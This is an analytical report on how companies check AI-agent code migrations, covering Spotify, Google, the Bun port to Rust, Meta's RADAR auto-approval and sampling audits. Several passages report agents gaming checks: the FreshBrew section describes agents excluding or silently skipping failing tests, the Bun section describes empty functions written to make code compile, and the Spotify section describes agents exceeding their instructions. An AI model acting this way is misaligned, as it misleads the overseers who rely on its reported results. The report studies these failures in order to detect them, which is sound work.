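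According to Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025), the company's engineers worry most about changes that pass every automatic test but do the wrong thing. Such changes are hard to spot in review when they are made across thousands of components. The agent cannot open a pull request until the relevant programs have formatted, built and tested its code. A separate model then compares the diff with the original prompt. Over thousands of sessions, this model rejected the agent's work about a quarter of the time, and the agent corrected itself in half of those cases. The most common reason for rejection was that the agent had gone beyond its instructions, for example by refactoring other code or switching off a flaky test.

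Spotify's judge guards against changes that the prompt didn't ask for. Switching from scripts to prompts created this risk, because a codemod does only what its rules specify. Spotify had not yet measured how often the judge is right, so the quarter of changes it rejected may include good ones, and we don't know how many bad ones it let through.

The practices at Spotify and Bloomberg conflict less than they appear to. Spotify's judge can reject a change, but any change it accepts must still pass the build, the tests and the owner's review. The fourth check in Google's identifier migration, which uses a model to assess whether an edit was necessary, works the same way. A wrong rejection wastes some work, and a fault the judge misses would have got through without the judge too. The judge becomes a risk when engineers trust it and read less of the code themselves.

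Google has also used agents to migrate code that has few tests. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that move machine-learning models from TensorFlow to JAX, two of Google's software frameworks. The agents can easily introduce a subtle error, because a standard component in both frameworks takes a small constant that defaults to 0.001 in TensorFlow and 0.00001 in the JAX version. If the agent doesn't write the old value explicitly, the new model still runs but computes slightly different numbers.

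Because these models had no suitable tests, the researchers wrote a checklist for each one, and a language model scored the new code against it without seeing the original. In a test on six models from YouTube, the full system satisfied about 78 per cent of the items on average, compared with about 39 per cent for a single agent without special instructions. The researchers say the checklist mainly measures whether the agents left anything out, and that a perfect score doesn't guarantee correctness. They used the scores to compare versions of the system, and experts still had to finish the code. Using a language model's scores for comparison is sensible and much less risky than using them to approve a migration.

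### What the companies counted

Reports by a system's builders can show that a migration was possible and where it got stuck. They are less reliable about how much the model contributed, how much time it saved and how many faults it left behind.

The model's share of the work depends on how it is measured. Nikolov and Taneja reported that the model wrote 80 per cent of the modifications in the identifier migration. Ziftci and colleagues later put its share at 69 per cent for all 39 identifiers, counting the characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace. By that measure, changing a test value from 1 to 1000000000000 counts as twelve characters and changing 31 to 63 counts as two, although only the second edit requires thought. When Google's engineers had a model convert 5,359 test files from JUnit 3 to JUnit 4, two versions of a Java testing library, about 87 per cent of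 the generated code entered the repository unchanged. That figure doesn't measure how closely reviewers read the code.

Most claims about saved time are estimates. The three engineers in the identifier migration thought that the system had halved their work, but they had no timed records and had helped to develop it through their feedback. Bloomberg's figure of well over a thousand person-days is the number of merged changes multiplied by the team's estimate of how long a manual migration takes. It leaves out the hours that owners spent on the pull requests. Google's reported speed-up of 6.4 to 8 times for the JAX migrations is based on two models. The agents cut the time from about 16 hours to two for one model and from 32 hours to five for the other. For small models, the experts estimated a speed-up of only 1.7 times, partly because reading the generated code took about as long for small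 models as for large ones.

Companies also choose what to report. Corchero and colleagues tried their approach in five areas and describe the two that grew into full campaigns. A later Spotify post, which shares the main title *Background Coding Agents* with the one on the judge, is unusually open about a failure. A team had to move about 1,800 data pipelines, programs that process data in stages, to new datasets. The pipelines used three frameworks, and the team gave up on automating the changes for one of them because its pipelines varied too much for a single prompt. Pipelines in the other two seldom had tests that ran at build time, so their owners had to test the changes by hand. The team delivered 240 automated pull requests and estimated that it had saved ten weeks of work.

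The largest gap in these reports is data on faults that appear after the merge. Ziftci and colleagues do not report how many of the 595 changes later caused trouble, and Nikolov and colleagues wrote that any long-term effect on quality remained to be seen. In the JAX migration, many of the new models weren't yet in use, so the researchers could not account for subtle errors. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) gives a production figure for another Google system, which uses a model to make slow code faster. After testing and human review, it had submitted more than 6,400 commits with a success rate above 99.5 per cent. That means about 32 failures at most, counting only those that somebody noticed.

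Google's move from x86 to Arm processors has the most detailed production figures, but most of them describe edits made by fixed scripts rather than models. Christopher and colleagues report that these scripts raised the share of applications ready for Arm in one release system from 4.8 to 59.6 per cent. A monitoring program then compared each application's crashes and errors on the two kinds of processor. If an application did worse on Arm, the program withdrew it, reported a bug to its owners and tried again after 30 days. Few of the models' edits in the other migrations had this kind of monitoring, which would suit them well because it doesn't depend on anyone reading the diff.

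Owners came to trust the scripted changes too. After about 300 software packages, 5 per cent of owners had refused to migrate. The refusal rate fell to 0.6 per cent over the next 600 or so. There were no refusals in the last phase, but this is weak evidence of trust because the changes had global approval and the team no longer had to ask the owners.

The Arm migration used a model only in an experiment on old commits. Christopher and colleagues undid 245 commits that had fixed builds or tests and asked their agent to make the repairs again. It succeeded in 30 per cent of cases. They call the result directional, because a repair may be wrong without any test failing, and later commits may have made some of the repairs easier.

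## What passing tests show about an automated rewrite

Google, Airbnb and Spotify let a model's edit go forward only after it passed automatic checks, usually including tests. How much passing proves depends on which tests run, what they check and who can change them. Google has published the fullest account of how to choose the tests, but its engineers designed that method for edits that follow fixed rules.

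### How Google tests a shard

Google tests each shard as it would an ordinary change, by running every test that depends on the edited files. Wright reports that the great majority of shards affect fewer than a thousand tests, out of millions. He admits that running all of them is probably overkill, since tests that depend only remotely on the changed files seldom fail because of the change.

Some shards affect far more tests because they edit code that nearly everything uses. Google groups these shards and runs every test that any of them affects once, against the whole group. Then, for each shard, it reruns only the affected tests that failed in the joint run. Suppose 50 shards each affect 200,000 tests, mostly the same ones, and together they affect 300,000. Testing each shard separately would take ten million test runs. If 40 tests fail in the joint run, Google needs 300,000 runs plus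 at most 2,000 more. Adding another shard requires few extra runs, because such a group usually affects nearly every test in the codebase already.

This saving could hide a fault. If the joint run applies all the shards at once, a test may pass only because one shard compensates for another, and Google would not rerun it on either shard alone. Codemod authors can avoid this by keeping dependent edits in one shard. The risk is greater when a model edits the code directly, because it might change what a function returns in one file and adjust a caller in another.

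### Flaky tests

Flaky tests, which sometimes fail on correct code, are a nuisance for one team but a serious obstacle to a large-scale change. If a shard affects 20 flaky tests and each fails at random in one run out of 20, at least one of them will fail about 64 per cent of the time. In a change with 400 shards, roughly 250 would look broken even if every edit were correct.

Rosie ignores any test that has recently been flaky because, according to Wright, Google's engineers have more confidence in a single machine-generated, behaviour-preserving edit than in such a test. He concedes that a shard could cause a fault that only a flaky test would reveal, but says this is so rare that people can sort it out by talking.

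Whether the rule makes sense depends on how often the edits are wrong. Take a test that always fails on broken code and fails 5 per cent of the time on correct code:

| Shards that break what the test checks | Chance that a failure is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% |
| 1 in 20 | 51% |

For a simple codemod, the top row is plausible, and an engineer who investigated every failure would waste nearly all of that time. The same assumption is hard to justify for direct model edits. In Google's identifier migration, people altered just over half of the model's changes. Many of those alterations would not have affected a test, but the true breakage rate was probably much closer to those in the lower rows. Ignoring a failed test there could mean dismissing a warning that is as likely to be right as wrong.

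Wright's reasoning also applies to a model-written codemod once somebody has checked its rules, because his confidence comes from the edit being uniform, regardless of who wrote the script. For direct model edits, rerunning the failed test is a better policy. On correct code, the test in this example would fail three times in a row only about once in 8,000 sets of three runs. Three failures would therefore be strong evidence against the edit, unless they had a common cause such as an unavailable server. Running the same test on the old code at the same time would usually reveal a common cause.

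### What a test leaves unchecked

Even a reliable test shows only that the program produced the results that somebody thought to check. Judging every possible result would require a complete description of what the program should do, which few programs have. Researchers call this the test oracle problem. Here is a small example:

```python
def close_account(account):
    account.active = False
    logger.warn("closed account %s", account.id)

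def test_close_account():
    account = Account(id=7, active=True)
    close_account(account)
    assert account.active is False
```

The test runs both lines of `close_account`, giving 100 per cent line coverage, but it checks the effect of only the first. This gap does no harm when a codemod changes `warn` to `warning`, because the codemod can't drop the account number from the message. If a model rewrites the line, it could drop the number and the test would still pass. The company might not find out until somebody searched the log for account 7.

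The problem gets worse if the model also writes the tests. Habibi, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CodeMeepo* that an agent that misunderstands the old program may repeat the mistake in both the new code and its tests. Their system translates whole projects into another language and checks them with tests that exist before the work starts and that the agents may not edit. The agents that write the code see only a report of what failed. But a project can pass every test and still lack a component that none of them uses, so another agent compares the old and new code and adds any missing part to the plan.

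On nine projects, Habibi and colleagues' system passed 18 per cent more tests than an earlier system that used the same model. They changed several things at once, so the gain is only weak evidence that the fixed tests helped.

### Migrations that change their own tests

Google's identifier migration changed the code and its tests together. The prompt also specified test identifiers above ten billion, so in an example from Ziftci and colleagues, 1 became 10,000,000,001. Values this large can expose code that still stores the identifier in 32 bits.

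They don't reveal every fault, however. In the invented toy shop, a function checks the first bit of an identifier like this:

```java
static boolean firstBitIsOne(long id, int shift) {
    return (id >> shift) == 1;
}
```

The expression `id >> shift` drops the last `shift` binary digits of `id`. After the migration the caller should pass 63, but suppose the model leaves the old 31. For the new test value, the expression gives 4 with a shift of 31 and 0 with a shift of 63. Neither equals 1, so the function correctly returns `false` both times, and the test passes despite the fault. Among positive identifiers, the old shift gives a wrong answer only between about 2.1 and 4.3 billion, a range that the prompt rules out.

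Replacing the old values also means the tests may no longer use any small identifiers, which the shop's existing toys still have. Engineers could avoid this by first running the new code against the old tests, which would often work because Java accepts a small number where it expects a 64-bit one. They could then add the large values and keep the small ones.

When a migration rewrites the tests, as at Airbnb, engineers can't use the old tests to check the new ones. Airbnb's engineers kept overall code coverage about the same, which is a good way to notice missing tests, but coverage reveals little about what the tests check, as the account example illustrates. Planting faults in the code is more informative. If an engineer makes Airbnb's counter add 2 instead of 1, both the old test and its replacement should fail. Habibi and colleagues warn that neither coverage nor the number of planted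 faults detected is a reliable measure of tests that a model wrote, so someone should still read a sample of those tests.

### Agents that pass by weakening the tests

An agent whose task is to make the tests pass can succeed by switching them off. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens when agents update Java programs from version 8 to version 17. It uses the 228 projects, out of 30,000 popular open-source ones, that worked on Java 8 but not on 17, had a suitable licence, and had tests that ran at least half of the code.

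Each agent had up to 100 steps to read and write files, search the web and run the build. A migration counted as a success if the project compiled, its original tests passed, and line coverage fell by no more than five percentage points. May and colleagues chose that limit after classifying 50 attempts by hand. Legitimate changes reduced coverage by less than 2.5 points, while every drop of more than five points came from what they call reward hacking, where the agent satisfied the measure without doing the job.

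| | Compiled | Tests also passed | Coverage also held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 63.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| o3-mini | 52.2% | 36.9% | 27.8% |
| OpenRewrite (fixed rules) | 54.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

About one in six of Gemini's test-passing migrations failed the coverage check. Across the seven models in the main experiment, the share ranged from 7 to 25 per cent. OpenRewrite, which applies expert-written rules, had no such failures, but it passed the tests in only 16 projects, mostly because its rules leave unforeseen problems to a person.

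Coverage fell for a different reason in each of three projects. In DaisyDiff, Gemini changed the build settings to exclude two failing tests. In native-lib-loader, GPT-4.1 altered a test so that it silently skipped itself on newer versions of Java. In the third project, o3-mini fixed the compilation errors, but an important component no longer started. The program caught the resulting error and logged it, so the test passed. This agent stopped too early but didn't weaken anything, so the gap between the last two columns doesn't measure only cheating.

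The coverage limit also lets some faults through. A project's tests could stop running 1,000 of its 20,000 measured lines and the rewrite would still succeed, and May and colleagues found many cases of reward hacking below the limit. They ran each model once, and the models date from 2025, so the percentages may not describe current agents, but the ways of passing a test without doing the work are unlikely to have changed.

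*MigrationBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses different safeguards for the same kind of migration. It requires that the names of the test methods stay the same and that the number of tests that run does not fall. These safeguards would have caught the exclusion in DaisyDiff even if coverage had barely moved. They would probably have missed the change to the test in native-lib-loader, which kept its name and could still count as run. Since both checks take little effort to run, a company could use them together and have a person review any edit to a test file. Banning such edits would be too strict, because the test in native-lib-loader relied on an internal detail of Java 8 and even a legitimate migration had to change it.

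With these safeguards, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 migrated 71.67 per cent of 300 selected projects. Liu and colleagues measured what they call approximate functional equivalence, which depends on each project's tests. Of 9,916 suitable projects, they set aside 4,814 that had no unit tests, and half of the rest had two test cases or fewer. In roughly three quarters of all the projects, passing every test would therefore have been little or no evidence that the migrated code still worked correctly. Large companies probably test their code better than the average open-source project, but they also have old code without tests.

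### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

Few rewrites have had as many tests as that of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and also installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory explicitly. Many of Bun's crashes came from mistakes in releasing memory, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude ported all 535,496 lines to Rust in eleven days in May. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in presenting the port favorably, though he is open about what went wrong.

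Sumner and the model first wrote a guide to expressing each Zig pattern in Rust. For each of the 1,448 files, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections. When a mistake recurred, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand, much as the author of a codemod corrects a rule. At one point the agents made the code compile by replacing troublesome functions with empty ones. He instructed the reviewing agents to reject long comments written to justify a workaround, and the problem stopped within hours.

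Bun's tests are in TypeScript and mostly exercise Bun from the outside, so the same tests could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. On Debian Linux, about 60,600 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, when everything passed on all six platforms. He reports that he didn't skip or delete any tests, and that he confirmed by hand that they were running.

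By 8 July he knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all of them since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. This is a shortened version of one:

```text
Zig:   assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == index);
Rust:  debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == index);
```

The Zig line and its Rust translation both add a file to a list and check the result. Zig always adds the file, but Rust removes the whole `debug_assert!` line from release builds, the versions that users install. Bun therefore stopped adding the file in those builds, which broke part of its development server, although debug builds still worked. A reviewer who compared the two lines could easily have approved the translation. The same fault can recur wherever an assertion in the original code also changes something, but once one case is known, a search for `debug_assert!`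 will find the others.

Other faults appeared only with unusual input. Bun crashed on one kind of text file if the file had an odd number of bytes. A placeholder value reduced the number of long filenames that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. *Rust port lands fixes across server, HTTP, and build* (2026), an unofficial log of Bun's development, records a further repair on the day of the merge. The Zig version had used TCP keepalive, which checks whether the other end of a quiet connection still exists. The port had lost this setting, so some requests could hang, but the tests had apparently still passed.

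Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports critics' complaint that some tests had been adapted to let the Rust version pass. Sumner's figure of no skipped or deleted tests doesn't settle this, because a test can remain in place with a weaker check. Some edits would have been reasonable, though, because an improvement can make a test fail. One test expected Bun to give an error on 25,000 nested tables, but the Rust version used less memory for each level and read the file successfully.

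Many people have used the port since the merge through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which has included it since 17 June. Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy, which contained the number of a Bun version that had not yet been released. Sumner says that hardly anyone noticed the switch. That is encouraging, but one application uses only part of what Bun can do.

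Sumner didn't consider the passing tests sufficient for a release. The stable version, announced in *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 August, fourteen weeks after the merge. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists the release dates that Sumner announced and missed. The team was also adding features and fixing older bugs, so only part of the delay can be due to the port.

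The total number of faults from the port is still unknown. *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred, 2026) reports 202 issues fixed in the next release, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports another 166 in October. Neither count separates faults that the port introduced from older bugs, so 19 is a minimum for the port's faults. However, Sumner could reproduce 128 bugs in the last Zig version that were gone from the Rust version by July. The port may well have made Bun more reliable overall, but nearly 1.4 million checks had missed at least 19 changes in its behaviour.

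### Comparing the old and new versions

In comparison testing, an engineer runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and investigates every difference. This needs no list of expected results, because the old version supplies them. Soares and colleagues tested refactoring engines this way, and the method also suits rewrites such as Bun's. A program that gave both versions random text files in the right format would soon have generated one of odd length and exposed the crash. It would probably not have generated more than 270,272 long filenames.

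Users can also compare a program's old and new versions. Prisma, a database company, describes a test that ran the same script on the Zig and Rust versions of Bun. Memory use passed 900 mebibytes after about 96 rounds on the Zig version, but peaked at about 118 mebibytes over 4,096 rounds on the Rust version. The old version shows only what the program used to do, including its bugs, so a person had to recognise this difference as an improvement. Comparisons are also awkward when a program sends payments or emails, which the second run must not send again, or when its output contains the time or random numbers.

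An equivalence proof covers every input instead of a sample. A tool translates both versions into logical formulas and asks a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying them, for an input on which the results differ. If the solver proves that there is none, the versions are equivalent within the tool's assumptions. Here are two ways to find the middle of a range in Java:

```java
(low + high) / 2
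low + (high - low) / 2
```

Suppose an automated rewrite replaces `(low + high) / 2` with `low + (high - low) / 2`. The two expressions agree on ranges of small positive numbers, so ordinary tests would pass. But if both values are 1,500,000,000, their sum is too large for a 32-bit integer, and the first expression returns -647,483,648. A solver could find such a case, but the engineer would first have to specify that `low` is never negative or greater than `high`. Otherwise the solver might report harmless differences, such as when `low` is 3 and `high` is 0, where the expressions give 1 and 2.

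Equivalence proofs become difficult for code with loops, calls to other libraries or network traffic, and no method can decide equivalence for all programs. The assumptions behind a proof can also be wrong or incomplete, and the refactoring engine JRRT still had bugs despite the use of formal methods.

Proofs are most attractive for a codemod because one proof about its rule can cover every edit. Python's `warn` method issues a deprecation notice and then calls `warning`, so an engineer who doesn't mind losing the notice can prove once that replacing `warn` with `warning` is safe for all 10,000 calls on real loggers. If a model edits each call directly, every edit that departs from this simple replacement needs its own proof.

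## Meta's automatic approval of low-risk changes

Engineers can rarely prove that an edit a model makes directly is correct, so somebody usually has to read it. In May 2026 Meta's engineers described RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that approves some changes without a human reader. It estimates the risk of a diff, has a language model read the code, and submits the diff if it passes every check. Scripted changes go through a shorter process.

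### More code for each reviewer

Meta built RADAR because its developers were producing more code than their colleagues could review. In one year the number of diffs per developer rose by 51 per cent, and Meta attributes more than 80 per cent of that growth to AI agents. The average human-submitted diff also grew by 105.9 per cent in significant lines of code. If both figures hold for the same developers, each now produces about three times as many lines. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours has been falling.

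He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found the same problem at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as AI-written, and developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

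The company mostly closed the gap with automated review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People also commented less often when they reviewed. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and approvals without comment stayed at about half.

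The merge rate fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage, and they had no data on incidents. A lenient reviewer merges more, so a steady merge rate is weak evidence that quality held up. The share of reverts can fall because the total number of pull requests is growing fast and nobody has yet reverted the newest ones. AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, probably only because developers seldom use AI to write them.

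### How RADAR checks a diff

RADAR first classifies a diff by who or what produced it, because the later checks depend on the source. A program's diffs are eligible only if Meta has admitted that program as a source. Such a source may be a configuration of the Codemod Service or a runbook, a predefined procedure that a system named RACER uses to generate diffs for routine tasks. Meta says it admits only sources with a record of safe submissions, few reverts and uncontroversial changes.

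Fixed rules then prevent RADAR from approving open-source changes, diffs that need additional reviews, or code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting.

The next check is the Diff Risk Score, which Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) developed in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* to predict how likely a diff is to cause a severe fault that affects users. RADAR uses the score as a percentile, so a threshold at the 20th percentile admits only the fifth of diffs with the lowest predicted risk. Meta has also used the score during code freezes, when the company holds back changes to protect an important event. Meta (2025) reports that engineers submitted more than 10,000 changes during one such event in 2024 with minimal effect on its products.

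*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment* (Abreu, 2024) gives results for a simple early version of the score. Holding back the riskiest 5 per cent of diffs would have stopped 18.7 per cent of severe incidents, and holding back the riskiest half would have stopped 84.6 per cent. This is much better than chance, but the half rated safer still caused 15.4 per cent of the incidents. The version in RADAR may well be more accurate.

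Finally, a language model reads the diff and looks for signs of safety and risk. Signs of safety include refactoring, dead code removal, extra logging, better error handling and updated tests. If the diff changes what the program does, the model judges whether the change is correct and too minor to need a person. The diff goes to a human reviewer if the model finds any sign of risk or if its confidence in any part of the change is below 8 out of 10. Diffs written by programs then wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them.

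Meta somewhat generously counts dead code removal as a sign that a change is safe, though it is hard to tell from the diff alone whether code is dead. AI reviewers also miss many bugs. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that in GitHub's test on 219 proposed changes, the best single-model setup caught 61.3 per cent of critical bugs and two models together caught 66.2 per cent. RADAR's reviewer has an easier task in one respect, because it can decline to approve a diff without finding the bug. Even so, without the other checks, its approval is weak evidence that a diff is safe.

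### Criteria for each source

Meta sets different criteria for four kinds of change:

| | Deterministic codemod | AI codemod | RACER runbook | Human author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Meta vets | The codemod | The codemod's configuration | The runbook | The author's role, on-call rotation and time at Meta |
| Risk score for each diff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI review of each diff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
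| Risk history | Not required | Not required | Last 60 days | Not required |
| Daily limit on diffs | No | No | Yes, for each runbook | No |
| Excluded code | Standard exclusions | Standard exclusions | Standard exclusions and a denylist | Standard exclusions and blocked files |

Meta applies what it calls Blanket AutoAccept to deterministic codemods. Once someone approves the codemod itself, all its diffs skip both the risk score and the AI reviewer. This removes more review than Google's process, in which a global approver still compares every shard with the expected pattern.

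Meta's AI codemods are probably batches of edits that a model makes separately in each file, sent out by the Codemod Service, rather than scripts that a model wrote. Meta contrasts AI codemods with deterministic ones, and a script is deterministic no matter who wrote it. Its AI reviewer also reads every diff from an AI codemod, which would be mostly wasted effort if one script had produced them all. A model-written script would presumably count as a deterministic codemod once somebody had approved it.

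On that reading, somebody reviews the configuration for direct model edits, but every diff still has to pass on its own. Surprisingly, Meta sets no daily limit for AI codemods, even though a flaw in the prompt could affect thousands of files before anyone noticed.

Runbooks have the tightest controls. RADAR checks each runbook's risk history over the previous 60 days and caps it at between 10 and 2,000 diffs a day. In one of Meta's organisations and its partners, runbooks on an approved list can submit diffs from the safest half. Other runbooks and AI bots, presumably including AI codemods, are limited to the safest fifth. Meta lets each organisation choose its own thresholds, and says one organisation has relaxed its threshold for bots so far that it effectively bypasses the score and relies on the AI reviewer.

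A diff by a human author goes through two steps. The first, RADAR Verification, requires the author to be a software engineer (managers included), a data engineer or a data scientist, or to have submitted more than ten diffs in the past year. Software engineering interns must have been at the company for at least 60 days. The author must also belong to an on-call rotation, the group that responds when something breaks. The diff must have an acceptable continuous integration result, and it can't contain certain phrases or touch certain files. By default, only the safest 5 per cent of diffs qualify.

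A diff that passes can land immediately, and a person reviews it afterwards. RADAR Approval waives that later review if the diff meets stricter criteria. The author can always wait for a human reviewer instead.

### Speed, reverts and incidents

Meta reports that RADAR reviewed 535,290 diffs and submitted 331,720 of them, with a peak of 25,000 reviews in a day. The revert rate for diffs that RADAR reviewed was a third of the rate for other diffs, and the production incident rate was one fiftieth.

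Meta compares the speed of RADAR's diffs with that of diffs reviewed by people. RADAR's diffs had a 35 per cent lower median time waiting for and undergoing review. Meta also says that the median time from publishing a diff to closing it fell by "over 330%", which is impossible, because a time can't fall by more than 100 per cent. Meta probably means that diffs with a human reviewer took more than three or four times as long. Some of this gap would exist even without RADAR, because small, safe diffs are quicker to review.

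### Why a low revert rate is not enough

RADAR approves diffs because they look safe, so they should cause fewer problems whether or not anyone reads them. In Abreu's figures, the half of diffs that the early score rated safer caused less than a fifth as many severe incidents as the other half, though people had presumably reviewed both. RADAR selects more narrowly, since it also excludes sensitive code and anything with a sign of risk. Meta's engineers call the diffs it reviews "qualitatively different" from those that people typically review.

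Suppose engineers revert 3 per cent of the diffs that people review and 1 per cent of those that RADAR approves. If people had also reviewed RADAR's diffs, they might have caught half of the faults, and the rate would have been 0.5 per cent. Skipping human review would then have doubled the reverts among these diffs, even though their rate is only a third of the other group's. Meta's statistical tests show that the gap between the groups is not due to chance, but not how much of it comes from selecting low-risk diffs for RADAR.

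Meta's revert rate may also make RADAR look safer than it is, because Meta divides by all the diffs RADAR reviewed, including the about 38 per cent that RADAR did not submit. People presumably approved some of those, but a diff that never entered the codebase cannot be reverted. If none of them entered it, the revert rate among submitted diffs would be just over half the rate for non-RADAR diffs, not a third.

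Both rates also depend on somebody noticing a fault. For example, a log message that loses its account number causes no incident, and if nobody reads the diff, the number could stay missing for months.

Meta's experts examined every incident, and Meta says that "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", apparently meaning that a reviewer would not have caught any of them. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the experts judged with hindsight and considered only faults serious enough to cause an incident.

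Meta could answer the question with a randomised trial. RADAR would pick a random share of the diffs it was ready to approve and send them to human reviewers instead. The two groups would differ only in who reviewed them, so Meta could compare their reverts and incidents. It could also count the faults the reviewers found. Meta has run experiments on code review before. Rigby, Rogers and Suskin describe one from winter 2023 that involved 28,000 authors and tested a new way of recommending reviewers.

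A trial would need relatively few diffs to compare revert rates. If the true rates were 0.5 per cent with human review and 1 per cent without, about 4,700 diffs in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. RADAR has reviewed five times that many in one day. Incidents are rarer, so comparing them would take more diffs. To distinguish one incident in 10,000 diffs from two, Meta would need about 235,000 diffs in each group, and the two groups together would contain nearly as many diffs as RADAR had reviewed in total.

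A company can also try out automatic approval while people still review everything. The software company Ona did something similar, according to Stark. For two weeks it tracked the pull requests that human reviewers approved without adding anything else, and found that they were mostly small changes with passing tests in code that wasn't sensitive. This helps to find candidates for automatic approval, but to measure the danger, Ona would have to count how often a person found a fault in all the pull requests that its agent would have approved. Stark also reports that developers accepted 88 per cent of the agent's feedback, but this figure doesn't measure how many faults the agent missed.

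### Moving the risk threshold

Meta raised RADAR's risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, so that the safest half of diffs could qualify instead of the safest quarter. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31 per cent of eligible diffs, and 26.31 per cent passed RADAR Verification. Meta says the change increased approvals without making the system less safe.

The evidence for the second claim is thin. Meta's results include approval and pass rates only for the period after the change. The revert and incident rates it cites, a third and one fiftieth, are the same overall figures for all 535,290 diffs, including those from before the change, so they could hide a rise in faults among the newly admitted diffs. Meta also acknowledges that it may have changed the model, the validation rules or the mix of sources at about the same time.

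A better test would count incidents only from the diffs between the 25th and 50th percentiles of risk. If the score works, these should cause more incidents than the safest quarter, and Meta would want to know how many more before raising the threshold again.

### Trusting a script and trusting a prediction

RADAR treats deterministic codemods very differently from AI codemods because approving a script means trusting rules that somebody has read, while a risk score indicates only that similar diffs have rarely caused serious trouble. A diff can be wrong and still have a low score, because a fault in an unimportant place seldom causes an incident. Finding a faulty rule in a script helps identify the other wrong edits, but finding a fault in an AI-generated diff shows only that the prediction was wrong in that case. Somebody would have to read the remaining diffs from the same prompt or runbook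 to find the others.

For people's own changes, trust in the author matters too. PyTorch (2026), an open-source machine-learning project, announced plans for its own version of RADAR, which it described as "predicated on trust of the author". The system would approve a change only if its author was a maintainer who could already approve changes to the same files. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the project now uses such a system, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and the software company Sonar describe similar ones. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, by the web company Vercel, reports that an agent reviews and merges most changes to one large repository without a human reviewer. PyTorch's restriction makes sense when the maintainer understands the change and would have had little trouble getting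 it approved. It offers less protection when the maintainer submits a model's code without reading it, because then no person has checked it.

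## Auditing language-model edits by random sample

Meta's RADAR predicts which changes are unlikely to cause trouble, but it doesn't measure what share of the accepted changes is wrong. A sampling audit estimates that share directly. A reviewer reads a random sample of the edits and uses the number of faults to calculate a limit on the share of faulty edits in the whole batch. The calculation doesn't depend on a rule having produced the edits, so it applies to a language model's direct edits as well as to a codemod's.

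### Acceptance sampling

Auditing by random sample comes from factory inspection. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed a way to decide whether to accept a batch of goods, called a lot, with as little inspection as possible. They did this work for the Bell System, then the dominant American telephone company. Bell's staff later helped develop sampling plans for American war supplies, and those plans evolved into a military standard, according to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982).

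In the simplest version, an inspector checks a random sample and accepts the lot if the number of defects doesn't exceed a set limit. Otherwise the inspector checks every remaining piece and replaces the defective ones. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, work through a lot of 1,000 pieces. The buyer wants protection against lots with 3 per cent defective, and the factory normally produces 0.45 per cent. These are some of the possible plans:

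| Pieces in the sample | Defects allowed | Chance that a normal lot fails | Average pieces inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.6% | 255 |

Under every plan in the table, a lot with 3 per cent defective has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, which Dodge and Romig call the consumer's risk. The plan that allows no defects has the smallest sample but requires the most work, because more than a quarter of normal lots fail it and somebody has to inspect them in full. An audit that allows no faults would often fail a fairly good model too. If 0.45 per cent of the model's edits are faulty, a random sample of 300 contains at least one fault about 74 per cent of the time.

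Dodge and Romig want each lot to come from one source under the same essential conditions. A lot of model edits should therefore come from one model, one version of the prompt and one kind of task. Files that have failed dozens of times, like the last ones at Airbnb, need a separate audit.

When a batch of edits fails, an engineer usually prefers to improve the prompt and rerun the model instead of reading every edit. The new output needs its own sample, and each rerun gives a faulty batch another chance to pass by luck. If 1 per cent of the edits are faulty, a sample of 300 contains no faulty edits about 5 per cent of the time. An engineer who reruns the model ten times without reducing that fault rate has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one clean sample.

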